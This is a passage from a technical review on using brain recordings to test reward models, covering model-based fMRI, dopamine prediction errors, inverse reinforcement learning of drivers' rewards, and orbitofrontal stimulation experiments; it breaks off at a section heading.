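Brain imaging can easily distinguish the patient person from the impatient one, because their values for the three offers have a correlation of almost exactly −1. It would be hard to tell from a noisy BOLD signal whether the patient person's discount rate is 0.005 or 0.01. At a rate of 0.01, the offers would be worth $24.51, $30.77 and $31.58. These values have a correlation of 0.96 with those at 0.005, so a signal that fits one set will fit the other nearly as well.

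Wilson and Niv (2015), in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?*, worked out the general rule. Suppose that the BOLD signal follows some true quantity with strength β, but the researcher uses a slightly wrong one. If both have the same spread, the regression will on average give

estimated β = true β × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between the two quantities. With a correlation of 0.9, the wrong quantity still gets 90 percent of the effect.

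Wilson and Niv applied the rule to learning. After each reward r, a simple learner changes its expectation V by the prediction error, r − V, times the learning rate α:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The table follows a slow learner and a fast one, who both start with an expectation of 0.5 and receive the same six outcomes.

| Trial | Reward | Prediction error, α = 0.2 | Prediction error, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
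| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.60 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.67 | −0.97 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.19 |

The learning rates differ by a factor of four, but the two columns of errors correlate at 0.92. Both learners have a positive error whenever the reward comes and a negative error whenever it doesn't, and this affects the correlation more than the differences in their expectations do. If a brain region followed the slow learner's errors, a researcher who assumed the fast learner's rate would still find about 92 percent of the effect.

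Wilson and Niv showed that when the odds of reward stay constant, the prediction errors from any two learning rates have a correlation of at least about 0.7. This makes it easy to find brain regions that seem to follow prediction errors but hard to confirm that they do. A learner with a learning rate of zero never changes its expectation, so its prediction error is the reward minus a constant. By Wilson and Niv's formula, the prediction errors of a learner with a learning rate of 0.2 have a correlation of 0.95 with the reward, so a region that responded only to reward would look very much like one that computed prediction errors.

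Scans from two earlier experiments, each with 16 people, supported this. In one, participants chose between symbols that paid up to 40 cents. Wilson and Niv tried every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the prediction-error signal in the nucleus accumbens hardly changed. In the other, participants chose among four options whose payoffs drifted over time, and the learning rate mattered more. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex correlated significantly with prediction errors when Wilson and Niv assumed a low learning rate, and with value when they assumed a high one. An analysis with a wrong parameter could therefore still find a significant correlation in a region but misidentify what the region computes.

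Researchers can separate reward from prediction error by entering reward and expectation into the regression separately, since a prediction-error signal should rise with reward and fall with expectation. This stricter test is also more sensitive to wrong parameters, as Katahira and Toyama (2021) found in *Revisiting the importance of model fitting for model-based fMRI*. They simulated 20 patients with a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 healthy people with a learning rate of 0.4, and gave both groups equally strong brain responses to prediction errors. Analyzing everyone with a learning rate of 0.3 produced a false group difference in brain response with an effect size of 0.68, and entering expectation separately raised it to 1.96. A wrong learning rate can therefore seriously distort comparisons between people even when it barely affects whether researchers find a signal.

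### No prediction errors in the dopaminergic midbrain

The usual procedure also treats the fitted parameters as exact, although a short experiment leaves them uncertain. Miletić, Stevenson and colleagues (2025), in *Joint models reveal human subcortical underpinnings of choice and learning behavior*, avoided this by fitting behavior and BOLD signals together. Thirty-seven people each made 342 choices between abstract symbols that gave points with different probabilities. Before each choice, a cue indicated whether to favor speed or accuracy. When Miletić and colleagues analyzed the same data in two stages, the correlations between people's change in urgency and the change in their BOLD signal were about 20 to 40 percent smaller than in the joint fit.

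Joint fitting is better for estimating how brain and behavior are related, but less suitable for checking a reward inferred from behavior, because the model's parameters then depend partly on the scan data.

The participants lay in a 7-tesla scanner, whose strong magnetic field helps image small structures deep in the brain. Miletić and colleagues found prediction-error signals in the striatum, most clearly in the nucleus accumbens, and in several other deep regions, including the amygdala. They found none in the ventral tegmental area or the substantia nigra, the midbrain regions that contain most dopamine neurons. The BOLD signal in the right substantia nigra, if anything, fell as prediction errors rose.

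This result differs from the monkey recordings, possibly because the two methods measure different things. Electrodes record the spikes neurons send out, whereas many researchers think the BOLD signal depends more on a region's input and local processing. To compute a prediction error, a region needs to receive the expected value as input. Miletić and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the BOLD signal in the substantia nigra was related to differences in value but not to prediction errors. The signal in the striatum may reflect dopamine that midbrain neurons release there. Earlier fMRI results for the midbrain also conflicted, perhaps because its nuclei are small and researchers drew their boundaries differently.

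A researcher who used BOLD signals in the midbrain to test an inferred reward could therefore wrongly reject it, even if signals in the same person's striatum matched it. Signals in the striatum are also hard to interpret. As the difference in value between the two symbols grew, the BOLD signal rose in the putamen and fell in the caudate, two neighboring parts of the striatum. Miletić and colleagues note that neural activity in the dorsal striatum can narrow blood vessels, so a falling BOLD signal there might mean that neurons are more active.

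### Inferring what drivers find rewarding

In the experiments so far, participants choose between a few options whose payoffs the experimenter controls. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such tasks are poorly suited to finding out what the brain itself treats as rewarding, and recommends more natural ones. In those tasks, researchers have no short list of offers to which they can attach values, so some of them use IRL. (Despite its title, *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) concerns something else, the brain activity of people who are themselves working out hidden rewards from other people's choices.)

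Lee, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Self-Report and Behavioral Laboratory Measures*, designed a driving game in which participants steer a car along a three-lane highway and try to go as fast as possible without hitting other cars. Every 0.2 seconds, the score rises by 0.2 × (speed/10)², so doubling the speed quadruples the points. A crash deducts 200 points and ends the drive, which otherwise ends after a minute, when the fuel runs out.

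From each participant's driving, the researchers estimated a separate reward function with *adversarial IRL*. One part of the program learns to drive like the participant, and another learns to tell the two drivers apart. The second part gives each action a score f and computes the probability that the action came from the participant. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, write this probability as

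e^f/(e^f + π(a|s))

where π(a|s) is the probability that the program's driver takes action a in state s. Once the two drivers are indistinguishable, the probability is always one half, so f must equal log π(a|s). This is the logarithm of how often the driver takes the action, the same quantity as in the derivation for maximum-entropy IRL. Standard adversarial IRL splits f into a reward and a shaping term, and the split depends partly on assumptions built into the program.

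Lee, Song and colleagues described each moment of the drive with 11 numbers: the participant's speed and lane, plus the speed of the traffic and the distances to the nearest cars ahead and behind in each lane. Across 47 people, the fitted models predicted 64 percent of actions correctly, compared with 20 percent by chance, but they predicted braking poorly. The inferred reward was very low for driving at top speed just behind another car. In people who described themselves as more impulsive, the inferred reward rose faster before they changed lanes to overtake.

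The inferred rewards also predicted scores on an impulsivity questionnaire better than summaries of driving performance did (correlations of 0.72 and 0.48). But the first figure is inflated, because the researchers had selected the rewards that correlated with the questionnaire in the same 47 people. The same laboratory later built a road-crossing game, which Jeong and Ahn describe in *A naturalistic reinforcement learning paradigm for characterizing real-world risky behavior*. That study used data from 309 people and a questionnaire about risk-taking, and the correlations in the test data were 0.31 for inferred rewards and 0.22 for performance. The inferred rewards thus seem to carry some information about personality that simple summaries miss. Lee, Song and colleagues left open whether the inferred rewards are the ones people actually experience, and suggested comparing them with brain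 activity.

### Drivers in the scanner

Lee, Oh and Ahn (2024) made this comparison in *Inverse reinforcement learning captures value representations in the reward circuit*, which they call a preliminary study. Ten students played the highway game in a scanner for four blocks of about nine minutes each. The researchers first analyzed only the timing of events, correcting for head movements and button presses. The BOLD signal in the striatum rose when participants overtook another car and fell when they crashed.

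They then averaged the inferred rewards and the BOLD signals across participants, from 12 seconds before each overtaking to 12 seconds after it. The two average curves had a correlation of 0.49 in both the nucleus accumbens and the putamen, and 0.76 in the dorsal caudate. Around crashes, the inferred reward did not correlate strongly with the BOLD signal in reward-related regions.

The correlations for overtaking are weaker evidence than they seem. The scanner took one image every 1.2 seconds, so the 24-second window covers about 20 images. With 20 independent points, a correlation of 0.49 would have a p-value of about 0.03. Lee, Oh and Ahn report p < 0.0001, which would require many more points. Nearby points on a smooth curve contain mostly the same information, so adding more of them makes the p-value smaller without adding much evidence.

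A larger problem is that almost anything that rises and falls around overtaking will correlate with the inferred reward. Suppose the reward at five successive moments is 0, 1, 3, 1 and 0, and the driver's excitement is 0, 2, 3, 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, even if excitement has nothing to do with reward. Attention, speed and the sight of a car going by could produce a similar curve. The analysis of event timing had already shown that the striatum becomes more active at overtaking, so any reward function that peaks near that moment would probably have matched striatal activity to some extent.

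The timing of the curves is also hard to interpret. The paper does not mention convolving the inferred reward with the blood-flow response. Without this step, the BOLD signal should lag about five seconds behind the reward, so a close match between the curves could reflect an earlier event, such as spotting a gap in the traffic. If the striatum follows prediction errors, spotting the gap might also affect the signal more than overtaking does, because the driver already expects the reward by the time they pass the other car.

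The delayed-money experiment was convincing because Kable and Glimcher showed that each person's BOLD signal matched that person's own discount rate. Averaging across drivers removes this comparison, and ten drivers with quite different reward functions could produce the same pair of average curves. Averages of so few people may also hide real differences between their brains. *Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (2026) reports that value signals in 179 people doing a learning task differed considerably depending on how they controlled their behavior.

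The mismatch at crashes may reflect an error in the inferred reward. Drivers do not mean to crash, but IRL assumes that people mostly do what they find most rewarding. When a driver misjudges a gap and hits another car, the program can therefore infer that crashing is not so bad. The drive also ends at the crash, so the program has no data on how the driver would act afterwards. Since the striatum became less active at crashes, the BOLD signal may have tracked how bad they were more accurately than the inferred reward did. With ten participants, though, the mismatch could equally be due to noise.

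Standard adversarial IRL assumes that people look far ahead. Kim and colleagues reanalyzed data from the original 47 drivers, letting the planning horizon vary with the traffic between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds. Their method correctly predicted 72 percent of actions in new drives, compared with 63 percent for the standard method. They report that the new rewards were nevertheless consistent with the standard ones. If the two sets of rewards are closely correlated, then by Wilson and Niv's rule they would explain a BOLD signal almost equally well, and scans of ten people are unlikely to show which one is right.

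Lee, Oh and Ahn planned to scan up to 50 people, but no results from the full sample seem to have appeared. Jeong and Ahn's poster, which includes data collected up to April 2026, still cites the preliminary study and leaves imaging of the road-crossing game to future work. With a larger sample, researchers could run a test like Kable and Glimcher's to see whether each driver's BOLD signal fits that driver's own inferred reward better than another driver's. If it did after the regression accounted for speed, score, button presses and the moments of overtaking, the match would be much harder to explain as a general response to passing a car.

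## Using neural data to choose between models that fit behavior equally well

The driving study used brain activity to check one inferred reward. Researchers also use brain recordings to choose between models that predict the same behavior but different brain activity. Bayes' rule shows how much a recording can contribute to that choice and how much still depends on assumptions.

### What a recording adds to the odds

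Call the two models M₁ and M₂, the behavior B and the recording N. Then

P(M₁ | B, N) / P(M₂ | B, N) = P(M₁)/P(M₂) × P(B | M₁)/P(B | M₂) × P(N | B, M₁)/P(N | B, M₂)

The left-hand side gives the odds in favor of M₁ after seeing all the data. The right-hand side multiplies the prior odds by two *likelihood ratios*, which measure how much better M₁ predicted the behavior and the recording. When both models predict the behavior equally well, the ratio for behavior is 1 and only the recording can shift the odds. But two rewards that differ by potential shaping imply the same prediction errors, so a signal that follows prediction errors also has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't shift the odds either.

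A model of choices contains no spikes or blood oxygen, so it gives a recording no probability until a researcher adds a linking hypothesis. Suppose a strong response to a cue has a probability of 0.9 under M₁ and 0.1 under M₂, provided that the signal follows value. A strong response then favors M₁ by 9 to 1, and someone who started with even odds should be 90 percent confident in M₁. But suppose there is an even chance that the signal follows something else, such as how noticeable the cue is, which would produce a strong response half the time under either model. The probability of a strong response is then

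under M₁: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

under M₂: 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3

The ratio falls to 2.3 to 1, and confidence in M₁ to 70 percent.

If a noticeable cue produced a strong response 90 percent of the time, the ratio would be only 1.8 to 1. Repeating the recording would hardly help, since two strong responses would give 1.98 to 1. More could never raise the ratio above 2 to 1, because under M₂ there would still be an even chance that noticeability explained them all. A different kind of experiment would help more, because its assumptions might fail for unrelated reasons. If it also favored M₁ by 1.8 to 1, the combined ratio would be 3.2 to 1.

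### The chosen option or the best one

When a cue offers a choice between two rewards, the prediction error depends on how much the whole choice is worth. Three standard learning rules give different answers. With Q(s, a) again for the value of an action and π(a|s) for its probability, the value of the choice is

- Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a) in the *actor-critic* method, which averages the options according to how often the agent takes them;
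- max_a Q(s, a) in Q-learning, which uses the best option;
- Q(s, a_chosen) in SARSA, which uses the option the agent is about to take. (The name stands for state, action, reward, state, action.)

Q-learning and SARSA often fit choices equally well. If the reward comes straight after the choice, both rules update the chosen option's value using the error r − Q, so they learn the same values and predict the same choices. But they predict different dopamine responses when the cue appears.

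Morris, Nevet and colleagues tested this in monkeys in *Midbrain dopamine neurons encode decisions for future action* (2006). Four images led to a drink with probabilities of 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent. On most trials the monkey saw one image, but occasionally it saw two and had to choose between them after a couple of seconds. The monkeys took each image roughly in proportion to its chance of reward, which gave the researchers many trials on which the monkey took the worse one. The table shows the value of a choice between the 75 and 25 percent images for a monkey that takes the better one three quarters of the time.

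| Learning rule | Monkey is about to take the better image | Monkey is about to take the worse image |
|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Q-learning | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| SARSA | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The dopamine neurons followed the SARSA pattern. *Choice values* (Niv, Daw and Dayan, 2006) describes their response to a pair of images as nearly the same as their response to the chosen image shown alone. The response took this form within 200 milliseconds, although the monkey could not act for another few seconds. The result also counts against the idea that the dopamine burst selects the action, since the choice already seemed to have been made elsewhere.

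Niv and colleagues add that this verdict depends on a "friendly interpretation". Responses to pairs varied much more from trial to trial than responses to single images, so the average may hide patterns such as monkeys changing their minds. The monkeys had also practiced so long that they were no longer learning, and the experiment could not show that the errors taught them anything.

#### A different answer in rats

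A year later, Roesch and colleagues (2007) recorded from the ventral tegmental area, part of the dopaminergic midbrain, in rats choosing between rewards that differed in size or delay. The neurons initially responded as if the rat had chosen the better reward, even on trials when it then took the worse one. This is the Q-learning pattern. In *Dopamine*, a commentary on the result, Daw (2007) suggested that theories of dopamine might need revising. The results of two later studies of dopamine release in rats' nucleus accumbens agreed with those of Roesch and colleagues.

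Researchers often attributed the disagreement to the difference between monkeys and rats, or between the parts of the midbrain they had recorded from. Hollon (2015), in *Mesolimbic dopamine transmission during decisions involving cost-benefit tradeoffs*, suspected that it came from the trials being compared. The two sets of results differ only when the animal takes the worse option, and those choices may be unusual. A rat that takes the worse option by mistake may still expect the better one. A rat that takes it to find out more may have a larger dopamine response because exploring adds a bonus.

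Hollon avoided relying on such trials by using effort to make rats prefer the option with the smaller dopamine response. One lever gave one food pellet for four presses, while the other gave four pellets but required 32 to 128 presses, depending on the rat. In some sessions rats preferred the easy lever, but the cue for the four-pellet lever still evoked more dopamine release when only one lever was available. On trials with both levers, Q-learning therefore predicts a large dopamine response even when the rat chooses the easy lever it prefers, while SARSA predicts a small one.

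The response was small, matching the response to the easy lever alone. It stayed small when the levers appeared five seconds after the cue, and when rats had to start each trial from a central position rather than beside one lever. When rats took the lever they did not prefer, the dopamine response again matched the lever they took. These recordings and the conflicting measurements of dopamine release both came from the core of the nucleus accumbens in rats, so differences in species or brain region cannot fully explain the conflict.

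The experiment also showed a problem with using dopamine to check inferred rewards. In those sessions, ranking the levers by dopamine response gave the opposite order to ranking them by the rats' choices. An inferred reward that correctly captured how much the rats disliked the extra work would therefore have conflicted with the dopamine recording. Dopamine neurons in monkeys seemed to combine flavor, amount and risk on one scale, but dopamine in rats may not combine effort with other factors in this way. Hollon concludes that choices cannot depend only on the values behind the dopamine response. Consistent with this, researchers later found that stimulating dopamine in mice did not change their choices.

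#### What the other option is worth

Lak, Stauffer and Schultz (2016), in *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards*, found a pattern that none of the three rules predicts. Two monkeys chose between a familiar image, which gave a large drink half the time and a small one otherwise, and a new image whose odds they had to learn. The responses of 99 dopamine neurons were larger when the monkey chose the better image. But when it chose the familiar image, whose value it knew well, responses were smaller if the new image was a good one. The best description was *relative chosen value*:

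Q(s, a_chosen) − Q(s, a_unchosen)

This difference explained 91 percent of the variation in the population's averaged response, compared with 65 percent for the value of the chosen image alone. But averaging removes most of the noise, and only 15 of the 99 neurons showed the effect individually.

Lak and colleagues present their result as a refinement of the earlier monkey experiment by Morris and colleagues, but the two results don't fully agree. When a monkey chooses the 75 percent image over the 25 percent image, relative chosen value is 0.5, so the pair should produce a weaker response than the 75 percent image alone. Morris and colleagues found that the two responses were nearly the same. One difference between the studies is that the monkeys in the Morris study had seen the images for weeks, while those in the Lak study were still learning.

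### Values for choosing or values for learning

In the dopamine experiments, the competing models describe different ways an animal might learn. Even when there is only one model, it may contain several values, and behavior cannot show which of them a brain region represents. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) examines such a case in rats.

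Each rat chose one of two ports by poking its nose into it. One choice made an outcome port on the left available 80 percent of the time and one on the right otherwise, and the other choice reversed these odds. The rat then had to go to whichever outcome port was available, where it received water with a probability of 80 or 20 percent. The better and worse outcome ports swapped at unpredictable times. The model that best fitted the rats' behavior learns the value V(o) of each outcome port o from the reward R it finds there, and uses these values to compute the value Q(c) of each choice port c:

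V(o) ← V(o) + α[R − V(o)]

Q(c) = Σ_o P(o|c) V(o)

The model also includes a tendency to repeat past choices, a bias toward one side and a response to unusual outcomes. Q(c), the value of a choice, drives choice directly, whereas V(o), the value of an outcome, is used for learning. The model needs both to explain the behavior, so a good fit does not show which of them the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) represents.

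The two values can differ because the rat chooses at one port and learns about another. Suppose the left outcome port is worth 0.7 and the right one 0.3. The choice port that leads left 80% of the time is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If the rat chooses that port but ends up at the right outcome port, a neuron that tracks the value of the choice port should still fire as it would for 0.62, while one that tracks the value of the outcome port should fire as it would for 0.3.

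Miller and colleagues recorded 477 single neurons and small clusters from the OFC of six rats. Of these, 36 percent followed the value of the outcome port when the rat entered it. Only 13 percent followed the value of the chosen port at their peak, and 7 percent followed the difference in value between the two choice ports. To avoid falsely detecting action values, a problem discussed later, the researchers compared each result with data whose trial labels they had shifted. The signals were small across the population. Outcome value explained at most 0.82 percent of the variation left after accounting for everything else, and neither choice-related value explained more than 0.29 percent.

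#### Silencing the OFC

The recordings alone would be modest evidence, but a second experiment relied on different assumptions. In nine other rats, Miller and colleagues used light to silence the OFC on some trials. Silencing it while the rat was at the outcome port made later choices less consistent with planning, but silencing it between the end of the drink and the next choice had no detectable effect.

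They then asked which part of the model they had to weaken to reproduce the change. For this they rewrote the learning rule so that old value and new reward had separate weights:

V(o) ← α_value V(o) + α_reward R + (1 − α_value − α_reward) E[V]

where E[V] is the reward that random choices would bring. Old value works as a summary of earlier rewards, so the possible impairments leave different traces in the next choice:

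| What silencing weakens | Effect of the latest outcome on the next choice | Effect of earlier outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Use of Q(c) in choosing | Weaker | Weaker |
| Use of reward in learning (α_reward) | Weaker | Unchanged |
| Use of old value in learning (α_value) | Unchanged | Weaker |

In the rats, silencing the OFC left the influence of the latest outcome about the same but reduced the influence of the two before it. Only a lower α_value reproduces this. Interpreting the recordings means assuming that firing follows value, and interpreting the silencing experiment means assuming that light mainly removes the information the OFC normally supplies. Either assumption could be wrong without the other, so agreement between the recordings and the silencing experiment is stronger evidence than more recordings would be.

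The result conflicts with studies of monkeys choosing between juices, in which offer value cells in the OFC seem suited to driving choice. It also conflicts with Kuwabara and colleagues' finding that inactivating the OFC in mice disrupted their choices. Miller and colleagues always gave their rats the same drop of water, so they consider whether the OFC drives choice only when goods differ in kind, as juices do. But other researchers silenced the OFC in rats choosing between flavors and found no effect on choice. Alternatively, the rat OFC may perform functions that primates divide between the OFC and a neighboring region.

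### Planning and habit-like learning

The rat task is a version of the *two-step task*, which Daw and colleagues introduced for human subjects in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011). In the original task, a person picks one of two symbols, A or B. Symbol A leads to screen X 70 percent of the time and to screen Y 30 percent of the time, while B leads to Y 70 percent of the time and to X 30 percent of the time. On either screen, the person picks again and may win money.

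*Model-free* learning is habit-like, and strengthens whatever choice came before a reward. *Model-based* learning uses knowledge of the transitions to plan. In simplified form, their values for a first choice a are

Q_MF(a) ← Q_MF(a) + α[r − Q_MF(a)]

Q_MB(a) = Σ_s P(s|a) V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the best option on screen s. Suppose all values start at 0.5 and α is 0.5. A person picks A, lands on Y by an unusual transition, and wins 1. The model-free value of A rises to 0.75 while B stays at 0.5, so this learner should pick A again. A planner instead raises the value of Y to 0.75. A is then worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675, so the planner should switch to B.

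Choices can therefore distinguish a pure planner from a pure habit learner. Most people fall between the two, and a weighted average fits them better:

Q(a) = w Q_MB(a) + (1 − w) Q_MF(a)

The weight w describes the mixture in a person's choices, but it does not show whether the brain computes both values. Daw and colleagues looked at prediction errors in the ventral striatum, which many researchers had expected to be purely model-free. They modeled the BOLD signal as

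BOLD = β₁ δ_MF + β₂ (δ_MB − δ_MF) + other influences + noise

where δ_MF and δ_MB are the prediction errors implied by each kind of value. If the signal were purely model-free, β₂ would be zero. It was positive, and larger in people whose choices showed more planning. The two strategies' influences had therefore mixed by the time they reached the striatum. The study scanned only 17 people, few for comparing individuals, and fMRI results change little when a model's parameters are wrong.

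*Model-based and model-free valuation signals in the human brain vary markedly* (2026) tested 179 people on a variant of the task and has far more statistical power to compare individuals. In the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, model-based value signals were strong in people who planned and absent in those who did not. Model-free value signals appeared in everyone, including people whose choices showed little model-free influence.

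A model-free signal in this region is about equally probable whether or not a person relies on habit-like learning (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), so finding one is no reason to think that they do. A model-based signal is much more informative. The brain can evidently compute a value that contributes little to choice, so an inferred reward may correctly omit it.

This finding also bears on an assumption in the rat study. Miller and colleagues found that adding model-free learning did not improve their fit to the rats' choices, and concluded that the rats' only expectations of reward were model-based values. If rats resemble people in this respect, they could have had model-free values anyway, and those values might account for some of the firing.

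The 2026 study also helps to explain *why* some people don't plan. They may know where each symbol leads but make no use of it, or they may never have learned it properly. Either way, their choices could look the same. The second explanation predicts a problem with *state prediction errors*, which measure surprise at where a choice leads:

δ_state = 1 − P(s|a)

With transition probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, this error is 0.3 after a usual transition and 0.7 after an unusual one. People who did not plan had weaker signals of this error in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the intraparietal sulcus. The researchers suggest that these people may have failed to plan partly because they learned the transitions poorly. They may instead have learned the transitions poorly because they had no intention of planning and so paid little attention to them.

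### Mixed signals, regional differences and missing models

Comparisons like these can go wrong when one signal carries different information at different times. According to the abstract quoted in Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Neurons Mull Over Your Options*, monkeys' dopamine neurons followed the value of an option just after it was offered, then gradually shifted to follow the upcoming choice. *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub* describes a similar shift in the ventral striatum. A researcher would conclude that such a response represents offered value if they analyzed only its early part, or choice if they analyzed only its later part. A BOLD signal would blur the two parts together. In the experiment by Lak and colleagues, the response between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds after the images appeared reflected only how new they were, and the effect of choice came later. Timing may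 also explain part of the disagreement between the monkey and rat studies, since Roesch and colleagues described only the initial response as following the better option.

Results from one brain region may not hold in a neighboring one. *Nucleus Accumbens Shell Dopamine Preferentially Tracks Information Related to Outcome Value* reports that dopamine release in response to reward cues differed between the shell and the adjacent core of rats' nucleus accumbens. If one region follows the SARSA rule and another follows Q-learning, no single rule describes the dopamine system, and pooling the recordings would favor the rule of whichever region supplied more data.

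Bayes' rule also compares only the models that researchers put into it. Suppose dopamine really follows relative chosen value, but a researcher considers only chosen value and best value. For the 75 and 25 percent images, the response should differ by 0.5 between the two possible choices if it follows chosen value, and by 0 if it follows best value. The true difference is 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1. If the measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.25, and happens to come out at exactly 1, the likelihood ratio is

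exp(−0.5²/(2 × 0.25²)) / exp(−1²/(2 × 0.25²)) = exp(6) ≈ 400

The researcher would favor chosen value by 400 to 1, although the measured difference is twice what that model predicts. Comparing the predicted difference with the measured one, as well as checking the ratio, would reveal the mistake. Comparing the response to the better image shown alone with the response when the monkey picks it from a pair would also reveal it. The two responses should be equal under chosen value but not under relative chosen value.

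## Changing choices by stimulating orbitofrontal cortex and dopamine neurons

In an interview about his laboratory's stimulation experiments, Padoa-Schioppa points out that value signals in the brain may serve learning, attention or emotion rather than choice. Stimulation can test whether they serve choice. If the firing of certain cells represents the value used to make a choice, extra firing should have the same effect as a better offer. An experimenter can therefore predict which way choices should shift and, with enough information about the cells, how far.

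Silencing a region is a less specific test than stimulating it and checking whether choices shift in a direction predicted in advance. Animals choose badly for many reasons, including drowsiness and confusion, but these are less likely to produce the predicted shift.

### Raising the value of both juices

Researchers usually stimulate neurons by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes nearby cells fire more. This works best where neighboring cells represent the same thing. In the part of visual cortex that represents motion, for example, a weak current biases monkeys' judgments of which way dots are moving. But in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), the cells for juice A are mixed in with the cells for juice B, so a current makes both fire more.

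Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causal to Economic Choices*, got around this by using range adaptation. Since each cell fits the session's whole range of values into the same span of firing rates, an extra spike stands for more value when the range is wide. If the current adds δr to the firing rate, Δr is the cell's span of firing rates and ΔV is the range of values for its juice, then

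added value = (δr/Δr) × ΔV

Suppose that one drop of A is worth three drops of B, and that the current adds 0.5 spikes per second to cells whose firing rates span 10 spikes per second, or 5 percent of the span. If the largest offers are two drops of A and twelve of B, the value ranges are 6 and 12, measured in drops of B. The current adds 5 percent of each range, which is 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B. The monkey is indifferent between one drop of A and ρ drops of B when 3 + 0.3 = ρ + 0.6, so the exchange rate ρ falls from 3 to 2.7 and the monkey chooses B more often. The table shows how the prediction changes with the offers.

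| Largest offers | Range of A | Range of B | Added to A | Added to B | New exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2A and 12B | 6 | 12 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| 2A and 6B | 6 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 4A and 6B | 12 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The exchange rate should change by (δr/Δr)(ΔV_A − ΔV_B), so the current should favor whichever juice has the wider range. This holds only if the decision circuit corrects for range adaptation, as Rustichini and colleagues concluded it does. If the circuit compared raw firing rates, the current would add the same amount to both sides and the choice would not change. The prediction also requires that most offer value cells fire more as value rises, because extra spikes in cells that fire less as value rises would signal a worse offer. In earlier recordings, the first kind outnumbered the second by about three to one.

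Two monkeys completed 97 sessions of about 500 trials each. Both offers stayed on the screen for one second, and on a random half of the trials a current of 50 microamperes flowed into the OFC on one side of the brain throughout that second. Across sessions, the change in the exchange rate correlated with the difference between the ranges in both monkeys (r = 0.53, p = 0.001 in one; r = 0.29, p = 0.024 in the other). The difference in range therefore accounted for about 28 and 8 percent of the variation in that change. Ballesta and colleagues did not measure how many spikes the current added, so they could predict the direction of the shift and that it would grow with the difference in range, but not how large it would be.

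The monkeys also tended to choose A more often in sessions where A had the wider range. A current that merely confused them might therefore have produced the predicted bias by making them choose their usual juice. But in 31 sessions where preference and range were not linked, the correlation was still 0.45 or higher. In 33 cases the researchers ran two sessions back to back with the same juices and electrode position, changing only the amounts on offer. The bias usually changed with the ranges, so neither the flavors nor the electrode's position explains it.

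The researchers attribute the bias to offer value cells because the other two groups of cells in the OFC could not easily produce it. Chosen juice cells do not adapt to the range of values, and chosen value cells adapt to the larger of the two ranges, whichever juice it belongs to. The monkeys also responded faster with the current on, as they normally do when offers are better. Stimulation that only roused them might also have sped up their responses, but it would not have favored the juice with the wider range.

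### Stronger and weaker currents

In another experiment, two monkeys saw the offers one after the other, for half a second each. Ballesta and colleagues delivered a current of 100 µA or more, usually 125 µA, during the first offer in 29 sessions and during the second in 25. In both cases, the current biased choices toward the other offer. The average exchange rate between the juices did not change.

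A strong current thus seems to disrupt the valuation of the offer on the screen. One possible reason is that cells already responding to the offered juice have less room to increase their firing than cells for the absent one. Another is that strong currents send spikes backward along a cell's output fiber, where they collide with natural spikes and cancel them. Suppose that A is on the screen, both offers are worth 3, and the current controls one fifth of the cells for each juice. The controlled cells add the same amount to both sides, but A's own signal falls to 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, so B's total is higher by 0.6 and B is chosen.

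Strong current also made choices more variable, but only when applied during the second offer, when the monkey could compare the two. This suggested that the current disturbed the comparison. However, 125 µA can also affect nerve fibers that pass near the electrode between other regions.

Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 µA. In 42 sessions with current during the second offer, choices became more variable, while the exchange rate and the order bias stayed about the same. In 49 sessions with current during the first offer, variability did not change, although one of two tests found a slight increase in the order bias (p = 0.02). Errors and response times did not increase, and the monkeys did not resort to choosing one side or repeating their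 previous choice. If the current had made the values noisier, choices should have become more variable with current during either offer.

| Current | Favors juice with wider range | Favors the offer shown without current | Makes choices more variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–15 µA | No | No | Yes, during second offer |
| 25 µA | Weakly | No | No |
| 50 µA | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100 µA or more | No | Yes | Yes, during second offer |

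Oddly, variability rises at the weakest and strongest currents but not in between. Ballesta and colleagues suggest that very weak currents mainly activate small inhibitory cells and so upset the balance between excitation and inhibition that a comparison may depend on. They had no recordings to confirm this, and they proposed the explanation after seeing the result.

Even so, the experiments support treating the exchange rate and the sharpness of choices around it as separate parameters, which is hard to justify from choices alone. With simultaneous offers, stimulation at 50 µA shifted the exchange rate without systematically changing the sharpness. In the later experiment, the weakest currents reduced the sharpness without shifting the exchange rate. The two parameters therefore seem to correspond to brain processes that can change separately. The evidence comes from one laboratory and three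 monkeys, one of which took part in all the experiments.

### Silencing the OFC

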